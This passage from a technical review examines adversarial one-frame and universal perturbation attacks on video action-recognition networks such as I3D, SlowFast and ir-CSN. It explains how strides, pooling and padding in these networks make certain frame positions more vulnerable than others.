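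Although the rates were low, the same frames were the most vulnerable to noise. In the first version of the paper, from November 2020, Hwang and colleagues used weaker noise, between −16 and 16, and I3D and SlowFast already showed a repeating pattern. ir-CSN was again more vulnerable than the other two.

Hwang and colleagues add that 100 randomly chosen clips were enough to find the most vulnerable frames. Testing 32 positions in each of 100 clips takes only 3,200 runs of the network and no gradients. It is plausible that this many clips can identify the phase, because eight frames share each phase, which gives up to 800 trials per phase. Whether they can identify the single worst frame is less certain. At a rate of 12%, about a dozen clips out of 100 flip, and another draw could easily give eight or sixteen. Hwang and colleagues don't say how many draws they tried.

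In 2020 they concluded from the noise results that the patterns come from "the structural properties of the models themselves" and not from the attack method. The results do rule out the attack method, but they can't separate the effect of the layout from the effect of training, because noise passes through the trained weights just as an adversarial perturbation does. In I3D, both the layout and training are involved.

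### Moving a perturbation to another frame

Hwang and colleagues also computed a perturbation for one frame and added it, unchanged, to a different frame of the same clip. Doing this for every pair of positions gives a 32-by-32 transfer matrix of fooling rates, with one row for each source frame and one column for each target frame. The diagonal cells, where source and target are the same, repeat the ordinary one-frame attack.

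A perturbation works in a new position only if the target frame has enough influence and the filters there respond to the same spatial pattern. In I3D and SlowFast, perturbations transferred well between the vulnerable frames, which the layers help explain. In I3D, a perturbation for frame 7 acts mainly through the fifth position of the first layer's filters. At frame 11 it passes through the same weights one window later, while at frame 8 it passes through the small weights of the second position.

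The target frame's high influence could explain some of this, since an influential frame is sensitive to almost any disturbance. Hwang and colleagues therefore compared the transferred perturbations with random noise. The perturbations fooled the networks more often, even though the noise had a larger amplitude (up to 64, against at most 16), so their advantage must come from their pattern. Vulnerable frames seem to share features that an attacker can exploit.

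The evidence on transfer between neighbouring frames is less clear. In the original paper, Hwang and colleagues report relatively high transfer between adjacent frames in I3D and ir-CSN, but not in SlowFast, whose slow branch skips the neighbouring frames. Their later paper describes the same results as high transfer between nearby frames for ir-CSN and low transfer for both I3D and SlowFast. Both descriptions can be right if I3D's rates are higher for adjacent frames than for most other pairs but still low in absolute terms. Very high rates would be odd, since a perturbation loses most of its effect when it moves from a frame the network uses heavily to the one beside it.

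The 2023 version of the later paper adds a matrix for a fourth network, X3D, a compact design that takes 16 frames instead of 32. Hwang and colleagues found high transfer in X3D and grouped it with ir-CSN, because in both networks a perturbation still works when moved to a nearby frame. Both also have a temporal stride of 1 in their first convolution, so that layer processes every frame in the same way. In SlowFast, whose slow branch receives every fourth frame, perturbations transfer well in steps of four. The fourth network makes the link to the early layers more believable, but X3D differs from the others in many ways besides its stride.

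This does not make X3D any safer. In the same paper, a one-frame attack at ε = 8 reduced its accuracy to 1.7% on clips it had classified correctly.

### How far the results show a cause

The claim became stronger between the two versions of *Just One Moment*. In 2020, Hwang and colleagues concluded that factors such as strides and max pooling "are related to" the vulnerability. In 2021, they wrote that it "is caused by" structural properties, and named strides, max pooling layers and the uneven use of frames. The evidence about the cause had hardly changed. They had widened the range of the noise and added the remark about 100 clips, but they had not altered a network to see whether its pattern would change too.

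Without such a change, the argument depends on comparing three trained networks that differ in several ways. ir-CSN lacks the early strides, but its filters also treat each channel separately, and it builds on a 152-layer image network, while I3D and SlowFast build on a 50-layer one. Either feature might even out the frames' influence or raise the overall fooling rate. The depth difference would be easy to remove, since the ir-CSN code in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmaction.models.backbones.resnet3d_csn* also supports 50 layers.

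The same code shows that not every stride causes the vulnerability. By default, ir-CSN has a temporal stride of 2 in each of its last three groups of layers, which reduces 32 frames to 16, then 8, then 4 time steps. This is at least as much reduction as in I3D. If a stride anywhere in the network were enough, ir-CSN should also have a repeating pattern.

There is a possible arithmetical explanation for this mismatch. Before the first of these strides, a frame passes through an ordinary convolution and three blocks, each with a temporal kernel of 3. With all weights set to 1 and the shortcuts around the blocks left out, this mixing reduces a 2:1 imbalance to 122:121. This narrows the claim to strides that act on unmixed frames.

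Counting routes still doesn't fully explain the results at the ends of the clip, and not only in ir-CSN. The worst frames of I3D and SlowFast are 31 and 29, the last in their series. If the worst frame were equally likely to be any heavy frame in I3D and SlowFast, and any of the 32 frames in ir-CSN, the chance of it falling at an end in all three networks would be 1 in 256. The edges do look special, although this calculation was also made after the results were known and deserves some caution.

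Hwang and colleagues suspect that padding zeros contribute to the weak point in ir-CSN. Padding could also contribute in the deeper layers of I3D and SlowFast, where the last time step is next to zeros. But padding adds zeros at both ends of the clip, so it would not explain why I3D and SlowFast are weakest at the end and ir-CSN at the beginning.

The content of the videos is easier to dismiss as a possible cause, and a test on frozen clips would rule it out entirely. Hwang and colleagues made such clips for their later paper by repeating a single frame. The perturbations that I-FGSM computed for these clips differed markedly between positions, although every frame was identical. Hwang and colleagues did not run the one-frame scan on the frozen clips, but it would be feasible because the networks still classified between 62% and 69% of them correctly. Any difference between positions that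 remained in that scan would have to come from the network.

### Later work

No independent replication of the scan, or newer scan by frame position, had turned up by October 2026. The closest thing to a repeat is a later paper by the same group, in which the one-frame attack at ε = 8 fooled I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN on 99.6%, 96.7% and 90.1% of the 1,900 clips, within a percentage point of the original rates. These results show that the attack is stable on the same trained networks, but not whether a second I3D, trained from scratch by someone else, would have the same weak frames.

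Recent studies of video robustness have mostly not compared individual frames. *VCR-Bench* (2026) tests many video classifiers against many attacks and reports the average attack success rate for each network over whole clips, which cannot reveal a pattern among frames. Attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against many of the networks, and some older designs resisted them better than UniFormerV2, which had the highest accuracy on unaltered videos. *VCR-Bench* concludes that how a network combines information over time seems to matter more than its size, which agrees with the general idea of Hwang and colleagues.

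In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing single frames. They train two cooperating programs, one for space and one for time, to find the sensitive parts of a given video, and test the programs on four networks. Because the method looks for weak frames in each video separately, finding a structural weakness would require counting how often each frame position comes up across many videos.

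*Appending Adversarial Frames* (2021) tested an attack that inserts extra frames into a video, and the fooling rate was almost the same wherever they were inserted. This older result need not conflict with the peaks in I3D and SlowFast, because four or more inserted frames in a row would always include one at a vulnerable position, and an inserted frame can differ from the frames around it far more than a perturbation of 16 allows.

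### Tests that would settle the matter

Some useful tests need no retraining. One uses a second implementation of SlowFast, which chooses its slow frames differently. PyTorch's *Example Usage* code spaces eight frames evenly from the first to the last and rounds down, which gives frames 1, 5, 9, 14, 18, 23, 27 and 32. If entry into the slow branch causes the peaks, they should fall on exactly these frames, with irregular gaps of four and five. None of the other proposed explanations predicts this pattern, and a scan with noise on a few hundred clips might be enough to detect it.

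Setting the temporal stride of the first pooling layer to 1 in the trained I3D network would give the later layers 16 time steps instead of 8. Accuracy would probably fall, but based on the published weight sizes, the pattern should then repeat every two frames, with odd-numbered frames weighted about three times as heavily as even-numbered ones.

These tests would show whether the pattern follows the layout in existing networks. Testing whether the layout creates the pattern during training would require training new networks. A reasonable design would be to train versions of one I3D that differ only in how they shrink the clip.

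| Version of I3D | Expected pattern if early skipping is the cause |
|---|---|
| Strides of 2 in the first two layers, as now | Repeats every 4 frames |
| Same, but the pooling layer averages pairs of time steps instead of dropping every second one | Repeats every 2 frames |
| Both strides moved to late layers | No clear repetition |

The averaging version separates the effect of shrinking the time dimension from the effect of skipping outputs, because it still gives the later layers eight time steps but discards none of the convolution's outputs. Training each version with both 50 and 152 layers would remove the doubt about depth, and using three random starting points for each would bring the total to 18 training runs. The late-stride version would also be slower, because its early layers would process 32 time steps instead of the 8 that the present ones process after pooling. As a cross-check,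 one could add early strides to ir-CSN, which should then develop the four-frame pattern it now lacks.

Repeating the runs matters most for the phase. If the heavy frames are 3, 7 and 11 in some runs and 1, 5 and 9 in others, then the choice among the four phases is due to chance during training. If training always favours the fifth position of the filter, the cause is systematic, and the padding would be the first thing to examine. The comparison should include the average and highest fooling rates as well as the shape of the curve, because a change that flattens the curve could still leave every frame as easy to attack as those of ir-CSN.

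## Controlled experiments on image networks: changing the stride, the pooling or the padding

Image networks take much less computing to train than I3D, and several research groups have trained near-identical copies that differ mainly in how they shrink their input. Most used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The results show that the shrinking layers affect how well a network withstands an attack. It is harder to tell whether those layers also create weak positions, because the attacks could change every pixel of an image at once.

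### Average pooling and the size of the gradient

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the overall size of the gradient in an untrained network hardly depends on the network's layout, but they found an exception: average pooling, which outputs the mean of each window instead of the largest value. Suppose a layer halves the height and width of an image. If it does this by skipping values, the gradient at each output passes back in full to one of four input values, and the other three get zero. If it averages the four values instead, each gets a quarter of the gradient.

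The sum is the same in both cases. But the earlier layers of an untrained network multiply the four quarters by random weights with unrelated signs, so they partly cancel. What remains is proportional to the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 1 for skipping and √(4 × (1/4)²) = 1/2 for averaging. In general, average-pooling layers with windows of $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$ values should shrink the gradient by a factor of

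$$\sqrt{a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}.$$

To test whether this still holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built networks with six convolutional layers and a downsampling layer with a stride of 2 after every second one. The downsampling layer used average pooling in some networks, used max pooling in others, and only skipped values in the rest. They trained 20 networks of each kind on CIFAR-10. All three kinds were about equally accurate, so accuracy cannot explain any difference in robustness between them.

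The networks with average pooling withstood attacks better than the other two kinds, but not as well as the theory predicted. Training increased their gradients about tenfold, which did not happen in the strided networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues could not explain why.

The pooling windows in this experiment did not overlap, so uneven overlap did not affect the result. Averaging helped by making the whole gradient smaller. Against a one-frame attack, it could also help by spreading the gradient over more frames. If I3D's first pooling layer averaged pairs of time steps instead of dropping every second one, the weight on the heaviest frames would fall from 0.11 to 0.065, based on the published weight sizes. The total for any four consecutive frames would stay at 0.17, so the share of each heaviest frame would fall from 65% to 38%. This calculation assumes that the learned weights stay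 the same, and the results on image networks suggest that retraining could undo part of the gain.

### Is max pooling better or worse?

Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2022), in *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling*, favoured max pooling. They reasoned that a perturbation has fewer ways to change the output of a max-pooling layer because only one value in each window affects that output. They took a small ResNet with four max-pooling layers and replaced these layers in three ways. The table gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over three training runs, with ε on the paper's own scale.

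| Version | Parameters | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 4.7 million | 94.5% | 62.0% | 38.0% |
| Strided convolutions | 4.9 million | 89.2% | 54.9% | 29.5% |
| Added convolutions, 1×1 filters | 5.3 million | 87.5% | 49.6% | 26.1% |
| Added convolutions, filters as large as the pooling windows | 10.2 million | 93.4% | 62.7% | 37.0% |

At ε = 0.1, the strided version is 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the max-pooling version, but most of that gap is present without any attack, when the difference is 5.3 points. The version with more than twice as many parameters does about as well as max pooling, so a larger network can make up for the missing layers.

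Matoba and colleagues also ran the comparison on LeNet, an older and simpler design, where the strided version had the same number of parameters as the original. Max pooling was 2.4 points ahead without an attack but slightly behind at ε = 0.1, 45.6% to 46.0%. Under stronger attacks it led again, by 18.0% to 12.4% at ε = 0.5.

The attack may also make max pooling look stronger than it is, and part of max pooling's lead could disappear under a stronger attack. Matoba and colleagues used the one-step method, which computes the gradient only once, and in a max-pooling window only the largest value receives any gradient. If a window holds the values 9 and 8 and the attacker can change each by up to 2, the one-step attack lowers the 9 to 7 and leaves the 8 alone. The maximum drops by 1, when lowering both values would have dropped it by 2. An attack in 30 small steps lowers the maximum to about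 7.5, because the gradient switches to the other value whenever that becomes the largest.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, used a stronger attack, with 20 steps, and their results favoured average pooling. They also trained their networks differently, on images that they perturbed during training, and changed a different layer. They compared pooling methods only in the last pooling layer, which reduces each channel's final grid of values to a single number for the classifier.

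The choice of pooling mattered much more when that grid was larger. In a standard ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, the final grid is 4×4, and the network classified 53.5% of the attacked images correctly with average pooling and 53.3% with max pooling. When Xu and colleagues reduced the strides so that the grid grew to 16×16, it classified 55.0% correctly with average pooling and 50.2% with max pooling.

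Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage of average pooling to unrelated disturbances cancelling in an average. The average of 16 such disturbances is typically a quarter as large as a single one, and the average of 256 is a sixteenth as large. A maximum picks out the largest disturbance, which tends to grow with the number of values. Their proof assumes that the disturbances are random and independent, and they admit that independence is a strict requirement. An attacker will try to push all the values in the same direction. The measured advantage of average pooling is therefore more convincing than their explanation.

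The three papers conflict less than they seem to, because Matoba and colleagues compared max pooling with convolutions and did not test average pooling. A ranking with average pooling first, max pooling second and strided convolution last would fit all three sets of results. This ranking is tentative, since the attack, the training method and the position of the layer differed between the papers.

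### Early strides and late strides

Xu and colleagues also varied where the strides occur in ResNet-18, which more closely resembles the difference between I3D and ir-CSN. The network has four stages, each with a stride of 1 or 2. The table shows how often the predicted label stayed the same under an attack with ε = 8.

| Strides in the four stages | Total stride | Label unchanged |
|---|---|---|
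| 2, 1, 2, 2 | 8 | 54.7% |
| 1, 2, 2, 2 (standard) | 8 | 55.7% |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 4 | 55.7% |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 4 | 56.5% |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 4 | 57.1% |

For both total strides, the networks that shrink the image later are more stable. Removing the stride from the last stage gains almost nothing over the standard network, while removing it from the second stage gains 1.4 points.

This is weak evidence that strides do more harm near the input, because the differences are small and a network that shrinks its input later also does more computation and was more accurate on unaltered images. Xu and colleagues think the extra capacity explains part of the benefit. They also warn that the best order may differ for larger images, because late strides make the receptive field grow more slowly. They did not measure whether some pixels had more influence than others.

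### Checkerboards in the gradient

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) looked at patterns across pixels to improve the maps that researchers compute from gradients to show which parts of an image led to a decision. These maps tend to be speckled, and the team traced much of the speckle to the layers that shrink the image.

Their clearest evidence comes from VGG-16, an older network that shrinks its input only in max-pooling layers. As the gradient passed back from the output, a checkerboard appeared in it at each of these layers. The checkerboard also appeared in an untrained VGG-16, so training is not needed to produce it. Replacing max pooling with average pooling removed it. Setting the stride of the max-pooling layers to 1 weakened it, while raising the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

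This result does not establish that max pooling creates weak positions, because Muzellec and colleagues measured how strong the fine patterns in the gradient were, not where their peaks fell. The position of the largest value changes from image to image, so the peaks could move with it, and the measured strength would be just as high.

They also found that removing the fine patterns from the gradient hardly changed how well it predicted the network's response to small changes in the input. Some of the checkerboard may therefore have little effect on the output, which is a reason for caution about any vulnerability that shows up only in gradients. The weak frames in I3D and SlowFast also showed up under random noise, which doesn't use the gradient.

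Strided convolutions, by contrast, can produce an uneven gradient pattern that stays in place. In *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, Kinoshita and Kiya (2020) removed it by putting a fixed averaging filter, as wide as the stride, in front of each strided convolution. Consider a one-dimensional convolution with weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ and a stride of 2. If every output has a gradient of 1, the inputs alternately receive $w_1 + w_3$ and $w_2$. With a two-step average in front, each input receives half of each amount, or $(w_1 + w_2 + w_3)/2$. This holds for any weights, so the pattern cannot return during training.

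Kinoshita and Kiya retrained four networks on CIFAR-10 with this filter, and all four became more accurate on the test images. ResNet-18 rose from 81.2% to 86.2%, and ResNet-101, a much deeper version, from 85.2% to 86.3%. These networks had learned the training images perfectly with or without the filter, so part of the gain may come from the blurring, which makes fine detail harder to memorise. The experiment did not measure robustness.

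I3D's first two layers have a combined stride of 4, so the filter would have to average four consecutive frames. Each frame away from the ends would then have a total weight of at most 0.17/4, or about 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the heaviest frames now.

### One extra pixel of padding

Uneven padding can change the weights a network learns. ImageNet, with more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is the usual training set for large image networks, and the usual input size is 224×224 pixels. Alsallakh and colleagues noticed that, at this size, common networks use the padding unevenly. When a filter of width 3 moves across 224 pixels in steps of 2, with one zero at each end, its first window covers the zero on the left, but its last window stops before the zero on the right. The same happens at every later layer that halves the image. During training, these filters therefore cover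 zeros only at the left and top edges.

To use the padding evenly, a layer with kernel *k*, stride *s* and *p* zeros at each end needs an input length of exactly

$$s\,(o-1)+k-2p,$$

where *o* is the number of outputs. For networks that halve the image five times in this way, suitable sizes are 193, 225 and 257. Alsallakh and colleagues therefore retrained five networks on images of 225×225 pixels. The extra row and column contained a constant value and no new image content, and they chose at random which side to add them to.

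The filters next to the shrinking layers, some of which had been clearly lopsided, became much more symmetric. Accuracy rose slightly in all five networks, by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. In ResNet-50, for example, it went from 75.65% to 76.01%. The two versions of each network differed only in input size.

The first layer of I3D has a kernel of 5, a stride of 2, two zeros at each end and 16 outputs. For this layer alone, the rule gives 2 × 15 + 5 − 4 = 31 frames, but the network receives 32.

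Uneven padding may therefore explain part of the lopsidedness in I3D's first layer, but this has not been tested. Only one window in eight contains zeros, but the share is similar in the last shrinking layer of a ResNet, which turns 14 positions into 7 and has zeros in one window in seven along each axis. So a share this small may be enough to tilt a filter.

One could test this by training I3D on 33-frame clips, which suit its first two layers, and checking whether the weights even out. Another test would be to train it on reversed clips. The fifth position should still have the largest weight if the padding is the cause, because the zeros stay where they are, but the largest weight should move to the first position if the cause is the order of events in the videos.

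Padding can also create a weak position without any attacker. Alsallakh and colleagues began their work after a traffic-light detector missed a clearly visible light that it had found one frame earlier in a driving video. The light had moved into a horizontal band where padding effects built up through the layers and lowered the detector's score to 7%. When the padding mirrored the edge of the image instead of adding zeros, the detector could find lights in that band.

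This error depends on position and comes from the network's layout, and the same may be true of the weak frames. It is most relevant to ir-CSN, whose weakest frame is the first one, next to the zero padding. If the zeros cause this weakness, an ir-CSN trained with repeated edge frames instead of zeros should not have a weak spot there.

### Blurring before skipping

Engineers normally blur a signal before reducing its number of samples. Without the blur, fine detail turns into false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing. Aliasing is also why wheels sometimes seem to turn backwards in films. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, pointed out that most convolutional networks omit the blur.

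Zhang's example is the row of values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 turns it into 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the row moves by one place, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang found that this large change comes from skipping every second value, not from taking the maximum. Max pooling at stride 1 gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and taking every second value of this row gives the first result when starting from the first place and the second result when starting from the second. Blurring the row with the weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 before skipping changes the results to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other.

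Zhang's method computes the maximum or the convolution at stride 1, then blurs the result before skipping positions. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points. It also raised consistency, which is how often the network gives the same label to two shifted copies of an image, by up to 2.1 points. Doubling the number of layers improved consistency by only 0.6 points.

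The blur, chosen to stabilise the output under shifts, also removes the imbalance that a stride creates between the influence of different positions. Zhang tried filters with weights in the proportions 1, 1; 1, 2, 1; and 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. In each filter, the odd-numbered weights add up to the same total as the even-numbered ones. In the last filter, for example, 1 + 6 + 1 equals 4 + 4. At a stride of 2, each value entering the blur therefore has the same total weight.

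In I3D, it would matter which layers get the blur. Zhang left the first strided convolution of his ResNets unchanged because running it at stride 1 on the full image takes a lot of computation. If one did the same in I3D and blurred only before the first pooling layer skips time steps, odd-numbered frames would still have about three times the weight of even-numbered ones. To remove this difference altogether, one would have to run the first convolution at a temporal stride of 1 and add a blur after it, which would double the computation in that layer.

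Temporal action localization is the task of finding where an action begins and ends in a long video. Systems for this task reduce candidate segments of different lengths to a fixed number of time steps. In *Low Pass Filter for Anti-aliasing in Temporal Action Localization*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021) added a blur along the time axis before this reduction. The network learned how much fine timing detail to remove from each segment.

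On THUMOS'14, a set of long videos with 20 kinds of action, the filter raised the detection score of a system with average pooling from 41.9 to 49.9 out of 100. Max pooling without the filter scored 44.7. The filter raised the scores of two existing systems by less, 1.6 and 2.5 points, and it slightly lowered the score of one of them under the strictest rule for matching the start and end of an action.

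Jin and colleagues used an I3D network to process the THUMOS'14 videos, but they kept its weights fixed and placed their filter after it, where the filter could not change how the early layers weight the frames. We therefore can't tell from their work whether a blur would protect I3D's weak frames.

### From pixels to frames

The arithmetic of strides, overlap and blurring is the same along every axis, so it also applies to time. The padding rule applies too, and it probably matters more in time because a clip has only 32 frames, while an image is 224 pixels wide.

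The comparisons between max and average pooling carry over less well to video. I3D's first max-pooling layer spans only one time step, so replacing its maximum with an average over the same window would leave the same frames heavy, though it might make the network more robust in general.

Attacks on whole images also do not show how influence is divided among positions. The closest image equivalent of the single-frame scan would be to attack one column of pixels at a time. In a network that skips pixels in its first layers, the fooling rate should rise and fall across the columns in step with the stride. This experiment would take far less compute than retraining I3D, and 224 columns would show a repeating pattern more clearly than 32 frames can.

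Blurring probably does more harm across time than across space, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, while a fast movement can change a large part of the picture from one frame to the next. When Jin and colleagues let their network learn the strength of the blur, it kept more fine timing for vigorous actions such as dunking a basketball than for throwing a discus. In a clip that uses every second frame of a 30-frames-per-second video, four frames span a fifth of a second. Averaging over them would even out I3D's use of frames, but it would also smear the quick movements that distinguish some actions.

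## Attacks on one frame or a few frames

An attacker who knows that I3D is weakest at frame 31 can perturb only that frame of a 32-frame clip. If the attacker has the clip and the network's weights, a single gradient computation gives the influence of all 32 frames, so studying the layers adds little. A weak position that stays the same from video to video is more useful to an attacker who must prepare the perturbation before seeing the clip or who cannot compute the gradient.

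### The worst frame of each network

Hwang and colleagues ran I-FGSM on the most vulnerable frame of each network and compared the fooling rates with those of an earlier attack, which they reimplemented.

| Network and frame | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Earlier sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, frame 31 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| SlowFast, frame 29 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
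| ir-CSN, frame 1 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

The main benefit of a one-frame attack on a 32-frame clip is that the other 31 frames stay unchanged. Attacking one frame does not save computation, because each gradient computation covers the whole clip. I-FGSM needs 30 of them per clip whether it changes one frame or all 32. An attacker who knows which frame to attack avoids trying all 32 positions, which would take 960 gradient computations.

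### A comparison built for recurrent networks

*Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018) presents the earlier attack, which was designed for recurrent networks. These networks process a video one frame at a time and keep a memory that each frame updates. If an attacker disturbs the memory at an early frame, the disturbance carries over to later steps even though their frames are clean.

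Wei and colleagues looked for a perturbation *E* that minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{t}\lVert E_t\rVert_2-\ell(X+E).$$

Here $E_t$ is the change to frame *t*, the double bars denote its Euclidean length, *ℓ* is the loss on the altered video, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large changes. Adding up the lengths of the changes to each frame favours changing few frames. If a perturbation has a total Euclidean length of 2, the sum is 2 when it sits in one frame but 4 when it is spread evenly over four frames, because the change to each frame then has a length of 1.

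They tested the attack on 40-frame videos from UCF101. Changing only the first eight frames fooled the network on every video, changing the first four fooled it on 91.8%, and changing only the first fooled it on 59.7%. Even when the attack could alter all 40 frames, the changes shrank through the video and nearly vanished in the last few frames.

I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN have no memory that runs forward through the clip, so the attack loses its main advantage. An experiment by Wei and colleagues pointed to this problem. They used one recurrent network to perturb the first 20 of the 40 frames, then tested the perturbed videos on other networks. The videos fooled other recurrent networks 82% to 97% of the time, but fooled a network that averaged over the frames only 67% to 77% of the time.

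The two attacks were also not held to the same limit on the size of the change. The sparse attack has no fixed ε, and Hwang and colleagues do not say how many frames it altered or by how much. At ε = 2, the two attacks perform almost equally well on I3D and SlowFast, and the sparse attack does better on ir-CSN. The one frame attack is clearly better only at larger values of ε, and there is no way to tell which of these values makes the comparison fair.

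A better baseline would be I-FGSM at a randomly chosen frame with the same ε. For ir-CSN, the single-frame scan approximates this baseline. At ε = 16, the attack succeeded on at least 75.4% of clips at every frame, so choosing the most vulnerable frame adds at most about 22 percentage points. The gain should be larger for I3D, where three out of four frames are light.

As the 59.7% shows, altering one frame was often enough to change the recurrent network's label, even though that network processes every frame in turn. The evidence that strides are to blame is therefore the repeating pattern of strong and weak positions, not the success of a one-frame attack.

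### What viewers noticed

Hwang and colleagues tested whether people notice the perturbed frame. They perturbed each of four videos at four values of ε for three networks, which gave 48 altered videos. Fifteen people watched the original and the altered version for three seconds each, in random order and with a grey image in between, and said whether they noticed a difference. Some pairs contained the same original video twice, to measure how often people report a difference that isn't there. The participants also compared the perturbed frames with the original frames as still images, shown for two seconds each.

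People often spotted the perturbation in the still images, especially at larger values of ε. In the videos, they reported a difference less often than for the identical pairs. The perturbation is therefore hard to see mainly because the frame is on screen for only 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second, or 40 at 25. Anyone who pauses the video on that frame has a good chance of seeing it.

The test is small. If every participant watched all 48 videos, each combination of network and ε has 60 judgements, which gives a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points. The judgements also come from only four videos, and a perturbation may be easier to notice in a still scene with a plain background than in a busy one.

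For comparison, the participants also watched videos altered by the flickering attack from *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2021), and they noticed the changes easily. This attack adds the same colour offset to every pixel of a frame and changes the offset from frame to frame, so the perturbation of a 90-frame clip consists of only 270 numbers.

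However, the flicker's visibility depends on its settings, and Hwang and colleagues do not say which ones they used. Pony and colleagues penalise both the size of the offsets and how abruptly they change. On a video of someone juggling, they judged a smooth flicker with an average change of 7.45% of the pixel range to be less noticeable than a rougher one with an average change of 2.97%.

They also argued against changing only a few frames, because such a pattern looks unnatural to viewers and is easier for image-based detectors to find. The viewing test, which did not examine detectors, contradicts the claim about viewers, at least for one frame and an ε of up to 16. One possible reason is that an I-FGSM perturbation brightens some pixels and darkens others, so its effect on overall brightness partly cancels, while a colour offset shifts the whole frame at once.

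### One perturbation for many videos

An ordinary one frame attack needs the clip in advance and a fresh calculation for each one. A universal perturbation avoids both. Hwang and colleagues computed it in nearly the same way, but at each step they averaged the gradient over *K* videos:

$$G=\frac{g_1+g_2+\dots+g_K}{K},\qquad g_k=\sum_{i\in I}\frac{\partial J(X_k,y_k)}{\partial X_k(i)}$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient from the *k*-th video, $X_k(i)$ is frame *i* of that video, $y_k$ is its correct label, and *I* is the set of frame positions that contribute. The attack then moves each pixel value a small step in the direction of the sign of *G*. Effects that differ between videos tend to cancel in the average, leaving a pattern that raises the loss on many videos.

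Such a pattern has to be stronger than one made for a single clip. Hwang and colleagues used 100 steps and an ε of 32, 48 or 64 (13% to 25% of the pixel range), and tested the pattern on 1,000 videos they had not used to make it. With gradients from the worst frame of 1,500 videos, an ε of 32 was enough to fool each of the three networks on more than 80% of the test videos. Random noise of up to 64 in one frame had fooled the networks on at most about 12% of videos, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain most of the effect.

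An attacker who knows which frames are vulnerable can get eight useful gradients from each video instead of one, because perturbations transfer well between those frames. Hwang and colleagues computed the perturbation from all the vulnerable positions and then added it only to the worst frame. With 500 videos, this pushed the fooling rate for I3D and SlowFast above 90% at every ε they tried, and 200 videos were enough at an ε of 48 or 64. They did not repeat this with eight light frames, so part of the gain could come from having more gradients.

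The viewing test stopped at ε = 16, so it did not measure whether people would notice these stronger perturbations. People could already see ε = 16 in a still image, so ε = 64 would be obvious in one, and it may be visible as a flash in the moving video.

The universal version of the flickering attack reached a similar fooling rate, 93%, on the original I3D design with 90-frame clips. It changed the pixels by an average of 15.5% of their range. But a random flicker with the same maximum strength fooled that network on up to 48% of the clips, so about half of the attack's success needs no optimisation.

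### When the clip's first frame is unknown

A surveillance system takes one clip after another from a continuous stream, and an attacker may not know where each clip begins, so frame 31 of the attacker's clip could be frame 14 of the network's. Attacks that came before the one frame attack dealt with this by training for every possible offset. For example, Pony and colleagues shifted the flicker by a random number of frames each time they updated it.

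Hwang and colleagues instead used the four-frame pattern of I3D and SlowFast. They added a universal perturbation to four frames in every 32, choosing frames whose numbers leave remainders of 1, 2, 3 and 0 when divided by 4. Frames 1, 10, 19 and 24 are one such choice, and the same positions repeat in the next 32 frames.

Suppose the network's clip starts at frame 3 of the stream. Stream frames 10, 19 and 24 are then clip frames 8, 17 and 22, and stream frame 33, the first of the next group, is clip frame 31. I3D is vulnerable at clip frame 31 and SlowFast at clip frame 17. The starting frame determines which of the four perturbed frames falls on a vulnerable position, but exactly one always does.

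With a perturbation computed from 1,000 videos, the fooling rate was above 70% in every case. The flickering attack with an unknown offset reached 83.1%, but on a different I3D model and with an average change of 18% of the pixel range in every frame. The four-frame attack changes an eighth of the frames by at most 13% to 25% of the pixel range, which averages no more than about 3% over the whole clip.

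Knowing the structure helps an attacker less than it seems to. Four frames placed at random in a 32-frame clip have about a 70% chance of including at least one of the eight vulnerable positions, compared with 100% for the planned placement. Four frames in a row always include one, and an attacker might perturb them without knowing anything about strides. From the period, an attacker mainly learns that four frames are enough and that there is no need to train for every offset.

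The guarantee also depends on how the network samples the stream. I3D usually takes every second frame of the source video. If the attacker perturbs stream frames 1 to 4, 33 to 36 and so on, the network reads only two frames from each group of four, covering two of the four phases. For half of the possible starting frames, none of the perturbed frames it reads falls on a vulnerable position. Perturbing eight frames in a row in every 64 would restore the guarantee while changing the same share of the video.

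At 30 frames per second, the disturbance would return about once a second. The attacker would also need to alter the digital stream, because the perturbation is a precise pattern of pixels. A flicker can be produced with just a lamp, and Pony and colleagues used a coloured light bulb in a room to make I3D label someone who was ironing as "drawing". They concede that people can see the flicker when the attacker knows neither the scene nor the timing.

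### Choosing frames by their content

Other attacks target frames that show something important, such as the moment a ball leaves a player's hand, on the assumption that these are the weak frames. They search each video separately for these key frames, usually without access to the network's weights, so their efficiency is measured by how many times they query the network.

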